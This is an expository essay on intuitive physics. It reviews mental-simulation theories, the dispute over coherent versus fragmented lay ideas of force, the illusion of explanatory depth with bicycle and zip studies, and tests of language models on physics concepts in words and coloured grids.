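A simulation from the true positions would make the predicted chance of a fall jump from 0% to 100% at an offset of 5 centimetres, but the viewer's confidence that the block will fall rises gradually. A viewer who runs only five simulations and goes with the majority will say about 17% of the time that the block with the 4-centimetre offset will fall. A person with an accurate rule for falling blocks can therefore give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

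Battaglia and colleagues had 13 people judge 60 towers of ten blocks. The average judgments correlated at 0.92 with the noisy simulation, compared with 0.64 with an exact one. The noisy simulation fit best with position errors of 20% of the length of a block's shorter side, as in the example above, plus small random pushes. With the same settings, its predicted direction of fall was within 45 degrees of the direction people chose for 89% of towers. People's answers varied about as much as they would if each judgment used three to seven simulations.

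The theory also explains an illusion in which people rated one delicately balanced tower as among the least stable, even though it stood. If each of nine joints in a tower had an independent 10% chance of failing in a simulation, and any failure brought the tower down, it would fall in 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, of simulations, even if the real one stood. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) made a stronger claim about colliding objects. They proposed that people make the best possible statistical inferences from Newtonian physics and uncertain vision, so that apparent violations of physical law come from the uncertainty (quoted in Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*).

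Uncertainty alone does not easily explain the curved paths people draw for a ball leaving a curved tube. Random errors in judging the ball's direction would put some paths on each side of the correct line, but people's curves tend to bend the same way as the tube. To explain that shared direction, the theory needs either a wrong rule inside the simulation or, as Smith, Battaglia and Vul propose, a way of answering that is separate from the simulation.

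### Objections to simulation

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found an error that mental simulation should prevent. Sixty people watched the start of animations in which a cannonball flew towards a falling sphere. They estimated the chance that the sphere would land on the grass and, separately, the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then land on the grass. The second chance can never be higher, because the sphere lands on the grass in every outcome it includes. Someone who estimated both chances by counting outcomes in the same set of simulations would therefore never rate the second higher. Yet the average estimate was 37.4% for the sphere landing on the grass and 44.7% for it being hit and then landing there. Further experiments with 180 and 100 people ruled out several other explanations and found the error in different scenes.

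Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting the sphere, and that the sphere lands on the grass 70% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the total chance of landing on the grass is 58%. But a person asked only about the sphere might leave out the cannonball and estimate 10%. If people did this half the time and otherwise estimated 58%, their average estimate would be 34%, which is below the 56% chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass.

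Bass and colleagues tested the idea on 60 people, and their model fitted the judgments very well. Its one adjustable number was the probability of simulating the cannonball when the question didn't mention it. The other probabilities came from participants' ratings, so the good fit supports the account of how people combine their estimates but is little evidence of whether they simulate the collision accurately. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error appears in some new physical tasks but not in others, which any explanation must also account for.

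Davis and colleagues object more broadly that simulation makes up at most a small part of physical reasoning. They point out that no single physics engine works for every situation, and that programmers often need long, expert work to simulate even familiar events. People also use shortcuts, as in an experiment where they predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. When the layout meant that any path had to reach one target before the other, they knew the answer much earlier than a simulation model predicted. Battaglia and colleagues likewise found signs that people use simple rules when simulation would take too much time and precision. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* adds that sufficiently general rules could be about as flexible as simulation, so a good fit to a simulation model does not prove that people simulate.

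Mental pictures can still help. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two glasses must tilt further before it pours. The glasses are the same height and filled to the same level, but one is narrow and the other wide. The narrow one must tilt further. If the water is 2 centimetres below the rim, a straight-sided glass 4 centimetres wide pours at 45 degrees and one 8 centimetres wide at about 27. Nineteen of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses got it wrong, but people did much better when they imagined tilting them. Since imagining the ball did not help people with the curved tube, visualisation must give access to some kinds of physical knowledge but not others.

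### Continuity and inertia

People hold some expectations about objects much more firmly than others. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) compared two, continuity and inertia. Continuity means that an object moves along one connected path and does not pass through other objects. Inertia, as they define it, means that a freely moving object does not suddenly change speed or direction. This definition is weaker than Newton's first law because it allows a ball to curve smoothly after leaving a tube.

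To test infants' knowledge of inertia, the researchers repeatedly showed them a ball rolling diagonally across a table and under a screen. Then the ball started from another corner. When the screen rose, the ball was either in a new place, straight along its path, or in the familiar place, which it could have reached only by turning 90 degrees. Infants usually look longer at events that violate their expectations, but those aged four and a half months tended to look longer at the ball that had gone straight, apparently because its position was new. Other experiments in the series suggested that some knowledge of inertia emerges at 8 to 10 months.

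Knowledge of continuity appears earlier than knowledge of inertia. In previous studies, infants of two and a half months looked longer when a ball turned up on the far side of a barrier that should have stopped it. The inertia experiments cannot rule out some earlier knowledge of inertia, because each tested only 16 infants and looking time is an indirect measure.

A gap between knowledge and action appears before children can talk, but it is almost the opposite of the adult one, since infants seem to know something that they do not act on. From about two months, their eyes follow moving objects as if the objects will continue along straight lines or smooth curves, and from about four months they reach ahead of moving objects in the same way. Yet young infants typically do not search for an object that has gone behind something, although their looking times suggest that they expect it to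 still exist.

Adults also treat the two principles differently. Spelke and colleagues found no published example of anyone drawing a path that had a gap or passed through another object. But people do draw a bomb that stops moving forward as soon as it leaves the plane, which violates even the weak form of inertia. People rarely make the first kind of mistake, so their mistakes about inertia are a poor excuse for an AI system whose objects vanish or pass through each other.

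### What a wrong answer reveals

In the results from Smith and colleagues, a wrong drawing was almost no evidence either way about a person's ability to predict motion. Of the 24 students whose bucket choices best fitted Newtonian physics, 19 (79%) did not draw roughly Newtonian paths, and neither did six (75%) of the other eight. The ratio of the second percentage to the first is 0.95. Eight people are too few for a precise figure, but even if all eight had drawn wrong paths, the ratio would have been only about 1.3.

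A wrong drawing is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a model for predicting motion, although it can still show that their explicit theory is wrong. The same is true of a language model's wrong verbal answer, if the model represents motion in more than one way. Researchers have found similar gaps inside some neural networks, but each system has to be tested separately. The evidence for the students came from a task in which they had to predict a fall they could not see.

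## Do people hold one wrong theory of motion or many separate ideas?

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether people hold one wrong theory of motion or many separate ideas. Özdemir and Clark (2007), in *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories*, call these positions knowledge-as-theory and knowledge-as-elements. A student who draws a curved path for the ball leaving the tube may be applying a general theory of motion or an idea that fits little besides tubes, and one drawing cannot show which. If people hold one wrong theory, their errors should agree from problem to problem, and a machine whose errors disagree would differ from people in an important way. If people hold many separate ideas, it is normal for them to contradict themselves about physics, and the untaught physics of a competent adult is itself a fragmented world model.

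### The coherent view

On the coherent view, a person's untaught ideas about physics form a small, consistent set that resembles a theory. McCloskey's impetus theory is the best-known example. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) summarises Carey's more general case. Carey distinguishes beliefs, such as "people are animals", from the concepts they connect. An adult can easily tell a child that people are animals, but a child who thinks of animals as creatures with wishes and goals needs a different concept of "animal" to understand the sentence as a biologist does. Concepts also depend on the theory around them, so it is hard to change one alone. Carey sees a paradox for teachers, because students need a framework to understand a science lesson and the lesson is supposed to supply it.

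Stella Vosniadou of the University of Athens proposes a looser structure, which she calls a framework theory. It consists of assumptions that children start forming in infancy and are mostly unaware of. In *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), Ioannides and Vosniadou give examples: unsupported objects fall, rest is the natural state of objects, motion needs an explanation, and force, heat and weight are properties of objects. Children then build specific theories that fit these assumptions. A child who learns that the Earth is round, but assumes that anything unsupported falls, may decide that the Earth is round like a pancake and that people live on top. Vosniadou expects the child to give up the idea of a pancake-shaped Earth more easily than the assumption that unsupported things fall.

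The same assumptions lead to the impetus belief. If motion needs an explanation and force is a property of objects, a stone that has left the thrower's hand must be carrying a force with it. Vosniadou and Ioannides predict from this framework that children will answer questions about force in a fairly uniform and consistent way. Vosniadou does not think that children reason like scientists, though, since they cannot state their framework and do not test it.

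### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, argued in 1988 that people's untaught understanding of physics consists of many small ideas, each triggered by particular situations. He puts the number in the hundreds or thousands and calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. They are "phenomenological" because people see them in everyday events, and "primitive" because they come to mind whole and seem to need no explanation. For example, most people asked why a harder push moves a cart faster can only say that this is how things work.

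One of these ideas is that more effort gives more result and more resistance gives less. DiSessa calls it Ohm's p-prim, after the law that current equals voltage divided by resistance. Another is that opposing influences can balance and cancel out. A third is that a force on something round makes it spin.

A p-prim account of the tossed coin has the same steps as McCloskey's, including the balance between two influences at the top of the toss. But diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, attribute the explanation to about half a dozen p-prims that happen to work together for a toss and often do not in other situations. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about what the same person will say about other problems.

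In one demonstration, diSessa and his colleagues asked children and teenagers what happens when someone pushes a block. Everyone said that it moves in the direction of the push. The researchers then stood a yo-yo on its edge, with the string wound under the axle, and asked which way it would roll if someone gently pulled the string. All six high school students said that it would roll away from the pull. It actually rolls towards the pull, because the string pulls at a point above the table and so turns the yo-yo forwards about the place where its rim touches the table. Apparently the block made the students think of pushing and the yo-yo made them think of spinning, because a tug on the string seems to turn the yo-yo backwards.

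Younger children did better. Five of the eight preschoolers and four of the eight elementary school children gave the right direction, but only one of the six middle school students did. Accuracy on the curved tube also fell between preschool and the school years. diSessa and colleagues offer a similar reason for the decline here, which is that older children know more about spinning things and so have an idea about spinning to misapply.

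Teachers can sometimes change which idea a situation triggers. Most beginners deny that a table pushes up on a book resting on it, but accept that a compressed spring pushes back. According to diSessa and colleagues, Brown and Clement found in 1989 that about 20 minutes of teaching could get students to see "springiness" in hard objects too, and the change lasted. The students already knew that springy things push back but had not applied that idea to tables.

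Jim Minstrell, another proponent of separate ideas, calls them facets. A facet is a small explanatory statement such as "heavier things fall faster", and he and his colleagues have catalogued hundreds of them. Facets are easier to put into words than p-prims, which may be closer to remembered sights and bodily feelings. Minstrell thinks teachers should recombine these ideas into better explanations. diSessa, for instance, regards students' idea of balance at the top of a coin toss as a rough version of the conservation of energy.

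### Twenty-seven questions about force

Ioannides and Vosniadou tested their prediction on 105 children, aged about 5 to 16, at one school in Thessaloniki. They showed the children drawings of stones, balloons and other objects that were standing still, being pushed, sitting on a hill, falling, or moving through the air after being thrown. For each drawing, they asked whether there was a force on the object, and why. Twenty questions concerned single objects, and seven asked for comparisons, such as whether a big stone had more force on it than a small one.

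The researchers identified four basic meanings of "force". An *internal* force belongs to an object because it is big or heavy. An *acquired* force belongs to an object because something has set it moving. The other two are *gravity* and a *push or pull* by an agent. The researchers predicted how a child with each meaning, or with certain combinations of them, would answer, and compared these predictions with the children's actual answers. They classed a child who fitted none of the patterns as "mixed".

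| Meaning of "force" | Kindergarten | Fourth grade | Sixth grade | Ninth grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (two versions) | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal and acquired | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Acquired | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Acquired, and push or pull | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Push or pull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gravity and other forces | 0 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Mixed | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Only 12 children gave mixed answers, so 88.6% counted as consistent. The meaning children gave to "force" also changed with age in an orderly way, from weight to something that moving objects carry. Their answers would be unlikely to form this pattern if they were making up each one on the spot.

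But a child can be consistent in this sense without holding a single idea. A child with the "internal and acquired" meaning says a stationary stone has a force because it is heavy, and a thrown one has an additional force because it is moving. Fifty-nine of the 105 children held combinations of this kind, and only 30 used one basic meaning throughout. A supporter of knowledge in pieces could describe many of the 59 as having two or three ideas, each triggered by a different situation. The researchers also adjusted their list of meanings after seeing the answers, which made a good fit more likely.

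### The American near-replication

DiSessa and colleagues put most of the Greek study's situations to 30 American children and teenagers, from preschool to high school. Each of ten question sets showed two situations, asked about the forces in each, and then asked for a comparison. The researchers used the Greek study's meanings of force and expected similar results, but only 5 of the 30 participants fitted any meaning fully. When the researchers excluded the preschoolers, who were hard to interview, and allowed two mismatches in ten, still only 10 of the remaining 21 fitted, nine of them in the vaguest category, gravity and other forces.

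The team checked whether its questions could explain the result. Some asked about "a force" and others about "a push or pull", but neither the wording nor the extra comparisons made much difference. The team also checked whether the students shared meanings that the Greek study had missed. If 27 of the 30 students had shared seven meanings, at least 39 pairs of students should have given matching answers, but only 11 pairs did. Random answers would have produced almost no matching pairs, so the students had something in common, but seven shared meanings could not describe it.

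Random slips might account for much of the shortfall. Four of the 21 school-age students (19%) changed their answer when an identical question came up later in the interview. If these changes were slips, each answer had about a 10% chance of being one, since a slip in either answer would make the two disagree. Each set required three answers, so even a student with one consistent meaning would complete a set without a slip 0.9³ = 73% of the time. That student would have at most two mismatches in ten sets 46% of the time, which is close to the observed 10 in 21 students. This estimate rests on four students and ignores some leniency in the scoring. DiSessa and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether those four slipped or noticed something different the second time. Still, we cannot tell from the replication's main figures whether students have a fragmented set of ideas or a coherent one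 that they apply with random slips.

Noise also makes the Greek figures harder to explain. The scoring covered nine groups of questions, and diSessa and colleagues believe that a child's answers had to fit on all nine. Even if every child had a perfectly consistent meaning, 89% of them could fit only if each group went wrong no more than about 1.3% of the time, and children are rarely so reliable. According to diSessa and colleagues, the scorers may have accepted answers that nearly fitted, or the interviews may have moved too quickly for children to have second thoughts.

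### Same physics, different answers

If people hold many separate ideas about motion, their errors should depend on features of the situation rather than vary at random. DiSessa and colleagues tested this by asking the same 30 people further questions, using real objects. In one comparison, a ball whirled on a string and another circled inside a tube. The string and the tube must exert the same inward force if the balls have the same mass and speed and the circles are the same size. But 12 of the 18 school-age students who answered thought the forces were different. Those who said which was stronger chose the string, which seems to pull the ball, whereas the tube seems only to be in its way.

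Another question was about two blocks leaning against each other. By Newton's third law, they push on each other equally, but many students treated the leaning block as the active one. The earlier test had put eight students in the same category, "gravity and other forces." Seven of them changed their answers depending on whether the big block leaned on the small one or the reverse, and the eight gave seven different patterns of answers. They had seemed to share one meaning of force only because the earlier questions did not involve leaning.

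Michael Ranney found a larger inconsistency in 1987 using isomorphic problems, which have the same physics and solution but different surface details. As diSessa and colleagues report, he asked people to predict the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go at the same point. Only 20% gave matching predictions. Among people who said the two situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% of the drawings matched, so failing to notice the similarity cannot fully explain the inconsistency. Ordinary unreliability cannot easily explain it either, although it would help to know how often people draw the same path twice for the same pendulum.

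People's explanations of motion look more coherent than their predictions. Anderson and colleagues (1992) varied features such as mass and speed across several of McCloskey's problems. According to diSessa and colleagues, the predictions depended heavily on these details, while the explanations were fairly consistent. For example, someone can draw a curve in one problem and a straight line in the next, and explain both by saying that the force ran out. This may be part of the reason McCloskey concluded that people hold a theory, since he interviewed them about their answers.

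A close study of one student supports both sides. In *Impetus then and now* (1989), Robin and Ohlsson divided an interview of about an hour into 101 passages and extracted 92 beliefs about motion. Ten of these beliefs appeared in five or more passages and together formed a version of impetus theory. The student used "momentum", "force" and "energy" interchangeably for the impetus. She could compare hypotheses and reject one because it led to an absurd result. But 51 of her beliefs appeared in only one passage. The researchers had also replaced specific words such as "rock" with "object", which made her beliefs look more general than her statements were. Still, each of the ten main beliefs came up in discussing at least two different pictures, so their generality came at least partly from the student.

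### Later studies and Vosniadou's replies

One early explanation for the conflicting results was language. The Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength or power, so a Greek child who says that a big stone has force may mean only that it is strong. Another explanation was that the two teams scored answers differently. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) describes several attempts to test these explanations. In 2009, Özdemir and Clark interviewed Turkish students and scored their answers with both teams' methods. The students' consistency was between the Greek and American levels but closer to the American, and the choice of scoring method did not explain the difference.

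Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh then applied both methods to 201 students in the United States, the Philippines, Turkey, China and Mexico. They reported in 2011 that scoring was, again, unlikely to explain the conflict. Students differed somewhat between countries, but too little to explain the gap between the original studies. Overall, the results were closer to those of diSessa's team.

Language cannot be the only source of variation, because results also differed between American schools. Clark and colleagues therefore compared students in two cities in Turkey, where the state sets the same curriculum everywhere. Students in the two cities did not differ significantly in their consistency or in the meanings they gave to force, although students did differ by age and specialist subject. This fits the idea that schooling affects how coherent students' answers are, but it cannot show what kind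 of schooling would produce the consistency found in Thessaloniki.

Vosniadou's later version of the framework theory allows for a good deal of inconsistency. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013), in *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, say the theory does not claim that students are always consistent. The framework only loosely limits the explanations they can give. A child might say that night comes because the sun goes behind the mountains, because clouds cover it, or because it travels to another country. All three explanations fit a flat, motionless Earth with the sky above it. Vosniadou and Skopeliti add that consistency is a matter of degree and that many intermediate cases are hard to classify, which is one reason different teams count different numbers of consistent students.

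They also argue that teaching itself can cause fragmentation. In one of their experiments, a third-grader who thought the sun went behind the mountains at night read that the Earth turns. He then wrote that when the Earth turns, the sun moves to another country. He had added the new fact to his old belief without seeing the conflict. This explanation is convincing for that child, but it does not fit the students diSessa's team interviewed. None of the high school students had taken a physics class, and none of the younger ones remembered learning about force at school. The Greek results do not show the expected pattern either. The ninth-graders had been taught the most mechanics but included no mixed cases, while four sixth-graders and six fourth-graders were mixed.

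A loose framework can fit so many answers that consistency is no longer a good test of it. A better test is whether untaught people ever break its basic assumptions, and diSessa and colleagues have a possible example. When they struck a bell and asked about forces while it rang, 11 of 20 school-age students described a force of vibration. Most who described such a force said it moved by itself, typically outwards from the bell. In the framework, a force must be a property of an object, and a force that travels through the air on its own is not. Vosniadou could reply that the students had picked up the idea from lessons about sound, and one of them did mention sound waves.

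The two sides now agree on more than their slogans suggest. Vosniadou and Skopeliti accept that p-prims may exist but think that children organise them into larger structures early on. They point out that people who apply Ohm's p-prim assume that only living things, or things that have been pushed or pulled, can make an effort. DiSessa says that no one thinks children are completely unsystematic. Clark and colleagues report that the two sides still disagree mainly about which ideas most influence others, and how stable combinations of ideas form and change.

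The answer may also depend on the subject. DiSessa and colleagues developed knowledge in pieces for subjects like mechanics, where people have a lot of everyday experience, and do not assume it applies to beliefs about the shape of the Earth. Samarapungavan and Wiers (1997) found that roughly 80% of the people they interviewed about evolution used one consistent explanatory framework.

### How to judge whether ideas are coherent

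DiSessa and colleagues warn against judging someone's ideas coherent without considering *contextuality*, the range of situations in which the person uses an idea. A narrow set of questions can make people look consistent, as it did for the eight students before anyone asked them about leaning blocks. A situation can also trigger more than one idea, or different ideas at different times, so a person's first answer may not be the only one they would give.

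It is hard to say what counts as a wide range of situations, because physics and everyday thinking group situations differently. Some preschoolers thought that a block's colour affected the forces on it, so two blocks that the researchers considered identical were different cases to them. People may see a balanced scale and a person's balanced karma as examples of the same thing, though physics does not cover karma. A physicist treats a pendulum bob and a trapeze artist as the same problem, but most other people do not. DiSessa and colleagues conclude that each way of thinking looks fragmented from the standpoint of the other. Testing people or machines only on problems that Newton's laws unify measures how far their ideas depart from Newton's grouping, and may miss some other order in them.

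The other warning concerns *specification*, or how fully a researcher has described the idea that people supposedly share. McCloskey stated the impetus theory in two sentences. For a quantity such as force, diSessa and colleagues think that a full description should cover five things:

- when a force exists
- roughly how large it is
- what kind of thing it is and where it is located
- how several forces combine
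- what a force causes

The Greek study dealt almost entirely with the first of these, and to some extent with the second. Two children can agree that there is a force on a block and disagree about everything else. In the American study, every high school student said that two equal pushes at right angles would move a block diagonally, but some younger students thought that the pushes would cancel out or that the block would move first one way and then the other. When one push was stronger, several expected the block to move only in the direction of that push. People can seem to share a theory when it is described too vaguely to show such differences.

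Even a full description of a student's ideas from one interview might soon be out of date. In *Assembly required* (2023), Brock, Taber and Watts interviewed four students aged 16 and 17 over six months, in blocks of weekly sessions, and repeated some questions about force to see whether the answers lasted. They advise teachers and researchers not to assume that an idea a student expresses is stable, or even that it is a single idea.

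These warnings also apply to claims of incoherence. Ranney's pendulum and trapeze problems show that people treat the two cases differently, but not whether they treat all pendulums alike or all people in flight alike. Someone with one reliable rule for objects and another for human bodies would fail his test every time. To detect such rules, a researcher would need to give each person several problems of each kind and repeat some to measure how much their answers vary by chance. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set an even lower standard for coherence. According to diSessa, he argued against Thomas Kuhn that scientific knowledge itself has at most "localized pockets" of logical order.

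## Do people and language models overrate their grasp of everyday mechanisms?

People often do not notice how little they know about a mechanism until they have to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question about the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding again after explaining, and gave lower ratings than before.

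Fully explaining how a zip works is harder than it sounds. Someone who knows only that the slider joins the teeth can use a zip all their life without being able to explain how it does so. The slider contains a Y-shaped channel that brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that a bump on each tooth fits into a hollow in the one opposite. When the slider moves back, a wedge inside it pushes the rows apart.

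Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts (such as the names of capital cities), film plots, and procedures (such as cooking pasta). If people were simply overconfident, their ratings should have fallen for all of these. According to *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and plots. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can mistake seeing a device's parts for understanding how they work together.

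### What the ratings measure

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people rating their understanding of a zip may think about what it does, and think about its parts only when they have to write an explanation. To test this, they had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 devices and explain two, a zip and a manual air pump. Some students rated their general understanding, as in the original study, while others rated only how well they understood the physical workings. The more specific instruction eliminated the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zip. Both groups had seen the original training examples, so those examples had not made the question clear enough.

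Ordinary speech has the same ambiguity. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio.

The question's vague wording may account for some of the apparent overconfidence, but it cannot account for people's poor explanations, which reflect real gaps in their knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also had some students compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, to draw out any hidden knowledge. The explanations stayed shallow, and the ratings fell further.

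In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson discusses another possible explanation for the drop in ratings, regression to the mean. If someone rates their understanding of a zip at 7 partly by accident, their next rating will probably be lower. But ratings that were accidentally too low should rise, so the average across a fair selection of items should barely change. Regression would lower the average only if the experimenters had picked items that people rated unusually highly. It should also affect ratings for facts and procedures, unless people rate those more reliably.

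Explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand others, which is harder to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023), people explained one item and re-rated six, and their ratings fell for the five they had not explained. In Wilson's first experiment, people explained six devices and re-rated twelve, and ratings fell more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. Participants may have imagined explaining the other devices and realised that they couldn't, or they may have become less confident in general. In the second case, the size of the fall would be a poor measure of what someone knows about a particular device.

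### Drawing a bicycle

In a 2006 study, Rebecca Lawson of the University of Liverpool tested what people actually know about bicycles by asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an incomplete sketch. They then chose the correct picture of each from a set of four, so that poor drawing would not count against them. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle.

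A bicycle's pedals turn the chain, which turns the back wheel, while the front wheel is free to steer. Many people drew the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. Others drew a bar joining the two wheels, which would make steering impossible. The table shows the percentage of people who made at least one mistake.

| Group | Number of people | Drawing | Choosing pictures |
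|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how the parts work | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts looking at a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |

Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled. But among all participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle. People can therefore learn to ride a bicycle without knowing what the chain does, although regular cyclists usually know.

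Telling people to think about how the parts work did not help. The second group's error rate was higher, probably mainly because a larger share of its members were women. Among non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men. Men's greater experience with bicycles may explain part of that difference, but non-expert men did about as well as expert women. A figure such as "44% of people cannot draw a bicycle" therefore depends heavily on who took part.

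The participants also rated their knowledge on a seven-point scale before and after the test. The first group's average fell from 4.6 to 4.5 and the second's from 4.2 to 4.0, but neither change was significant. The experts' average rose from 5.4 to 5.6. The test sheet did not give the answers, so many people may not have realised they had made a mistake. Those who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, but in the first group the initial ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in errors (a correlation of −0.43).

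### Why people can manage with so little

One reason is that people have little need to remember the details of a device they can usually look at. Non-experts who could see a real bicycle made about as few mistakes as the experts did from memory.

Using a device also takes much less knowledge than explaining it. A rider needs to know that pushing the top pedal forward and down moves the bicycle, but not how the force reaches the back wheel. Designers can reduce the knowledge needed even further by shaping a device so that it is hard to use wrongly.

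In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different. In his account, people can leave much of the explaining to others. But they may confuse other people's knowledge with their own. Wilson describes a 2016 study by Sloman and Rabb in which people rated their own understanding of invented phenomena higher if they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily available.

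*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems may have the same effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

A thin model fails when the user has to predict something the device does not show. People who want to warm a cold room quickly often turn the thermostat all the way up. An ordinary thermostat just switches the heating off when the room reaches the chosen temperature, so a higher setting does not heat the room faster. The mistake resembles diSessa's p-prim that more effort gives more result, which holds for a tap or an accelerator pedal.

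### Physical concepts in words and in grids

Language models can describe many mechanisms much better than Lawson's participants could draw a bicycle. To find out whether such descriptions reflect understanding, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 52 high-school physics concepts, including gravity, inertia and buoyancy. Their paper's title, *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, uses a 2021 term for a system that repeats words according to their statistical patterns without understanding them.

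In the verbal test, a model read a definition from Wikipedia with the name of the concept removed and chose the name from four options. GPT-4 scored 95%. Human judges also found no factual errors in GPT-4's own descriptions of the concepts.

The other test used small grids of coloured cells. Each question showed three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, all illustrating the same concept. For gravity, one pair showed something like an apple falling from a tree, and others showed less obvious examples, such as the curved path of a projectile. Models received the grids as numbers or, if they could process pictures, as images. They again chose from four concepts, so guessing would score 25%. Yu and colleagues drew the "core" grids to illustrate physics. The "associative" grids were puzzles from an existing abstract set that reminded the researchers of physical concepts.

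| | Definitions in words | Core grids | Associative grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, shown images | – | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini | – | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | – | 89.5% | 77.8% |

The newest of these models dates from January 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The scores still show how far apart two measures of the same knowledge can be. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 on the definitions but no better than chance on the core grids, a failure that the definitions test alone would not have revealed.

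Yu and colleagues tested whether misreading the grids could explain the models' failures. GPT-4o was right 86.7% of the time when asked to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and how they changed. If its errors were independent, it would read all three pairs in a question correctly about 65% of the time. If it always chose the right concept in those cases and guessed otherwise, it would score about 74%. It actually scored 45.2%, so misreading probably explains only part of the failure.

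GPT-4 also did no better on the core grids after seeing three or nine worked examples of other concepts. Additional training on grids left two smaller models, Mistral and Llama-3, close to chance. The training result is less informative about stronger models, because these two had shown almost no ability on the task beforehand.

The test also measures more than physics, because recognising gravity in a few coloured squares requires guessing what the person who drew them had in mind. People share pictorial conventions from textbooks. About 10% of the time, human participants thought that none of the four answers fitted the associative grids. A model's strategy affects its score too. DeepSeek-R1 tended to look for an exact rule that turned each "before" into its "after". This worked well on the associative grids, which came from puzzles with exact rules, but badly on most of the core grids,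 which had no such rule.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models lacked deep understanding. It is safer to conclude only that the models could not connect what they could say about a concept with a drawing of it, whereas people usually could. People have similar trouble with some changes of format, as when they draw different paths for a pendulum bob and a trapeze artist, but they did better than the models on this test.

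### Asking a model to rate itself

Yu and colleagues did not ask the models how well they understood gravity, so their results cannot show whether the models overrated themselves. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would test this more directly. A researcher could ask a model to rate its understanding of a zip, explain how the zip works, and then rate its understanding again. Published experiments of this kind on language models are hard to find, and their results would be harder to interpret than results from people.

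When people try to explain a mechanism, they get stuck at the part they do not know, and most of them notice. A language model can continue explaining a zip fluently whether or not it represents how the slider works. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that we usually take a human expert's explanation as evidence that they grasp the causes involved, but that it is unclear whether we can do the same for a language model. If a model's rating of its own understanding stayed the same after it explained a zip, the explanation might have been either correct or wrong but fluent.

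A fall in the rating would be ambiguous too. Language models learn from text in which people admit they knew less than they thought, and probably from papers about the illusion itself. A model could give a lower rating the second time because that is the usual pattern in such text.

The human experiments suggest controls for testing language models. Repeating the first rating in separate conversations would show how much it varies by chance. Asking about facts and procedures would show whether any fall in ratings was specific to mechanisms. Meyers and colleagues had some people copy out an explanation instead of writing their own, and those people's ratings fell less. Making the same comparison with a language model would help separate the effect of writing an explanation from that of having one in the conversation.

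The most useful addition would be an independent measure of what the model knows. Researchers could ask it about unfamiliar changes to each device, such as a zip with one row of teeth spaced more widely than the other. Suppose a model answers 90% of these questions correctly for some devices and 40% for others, but rates its understanding of all of them 6 out of 7. Its ratings then don't show which devices it understands better.

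### Three different failures

Overrating one's understanding is a mistake about one's own knowledge, and it does not show how good a person's or machine's model of a bicycle is. Someone who rates their understanding of bicycles at 6 out of 7 and then draws the chain around both wheels has overrated it, but a person who makes the same drawing after giving themselves a 1 has not, although they may know just as little.

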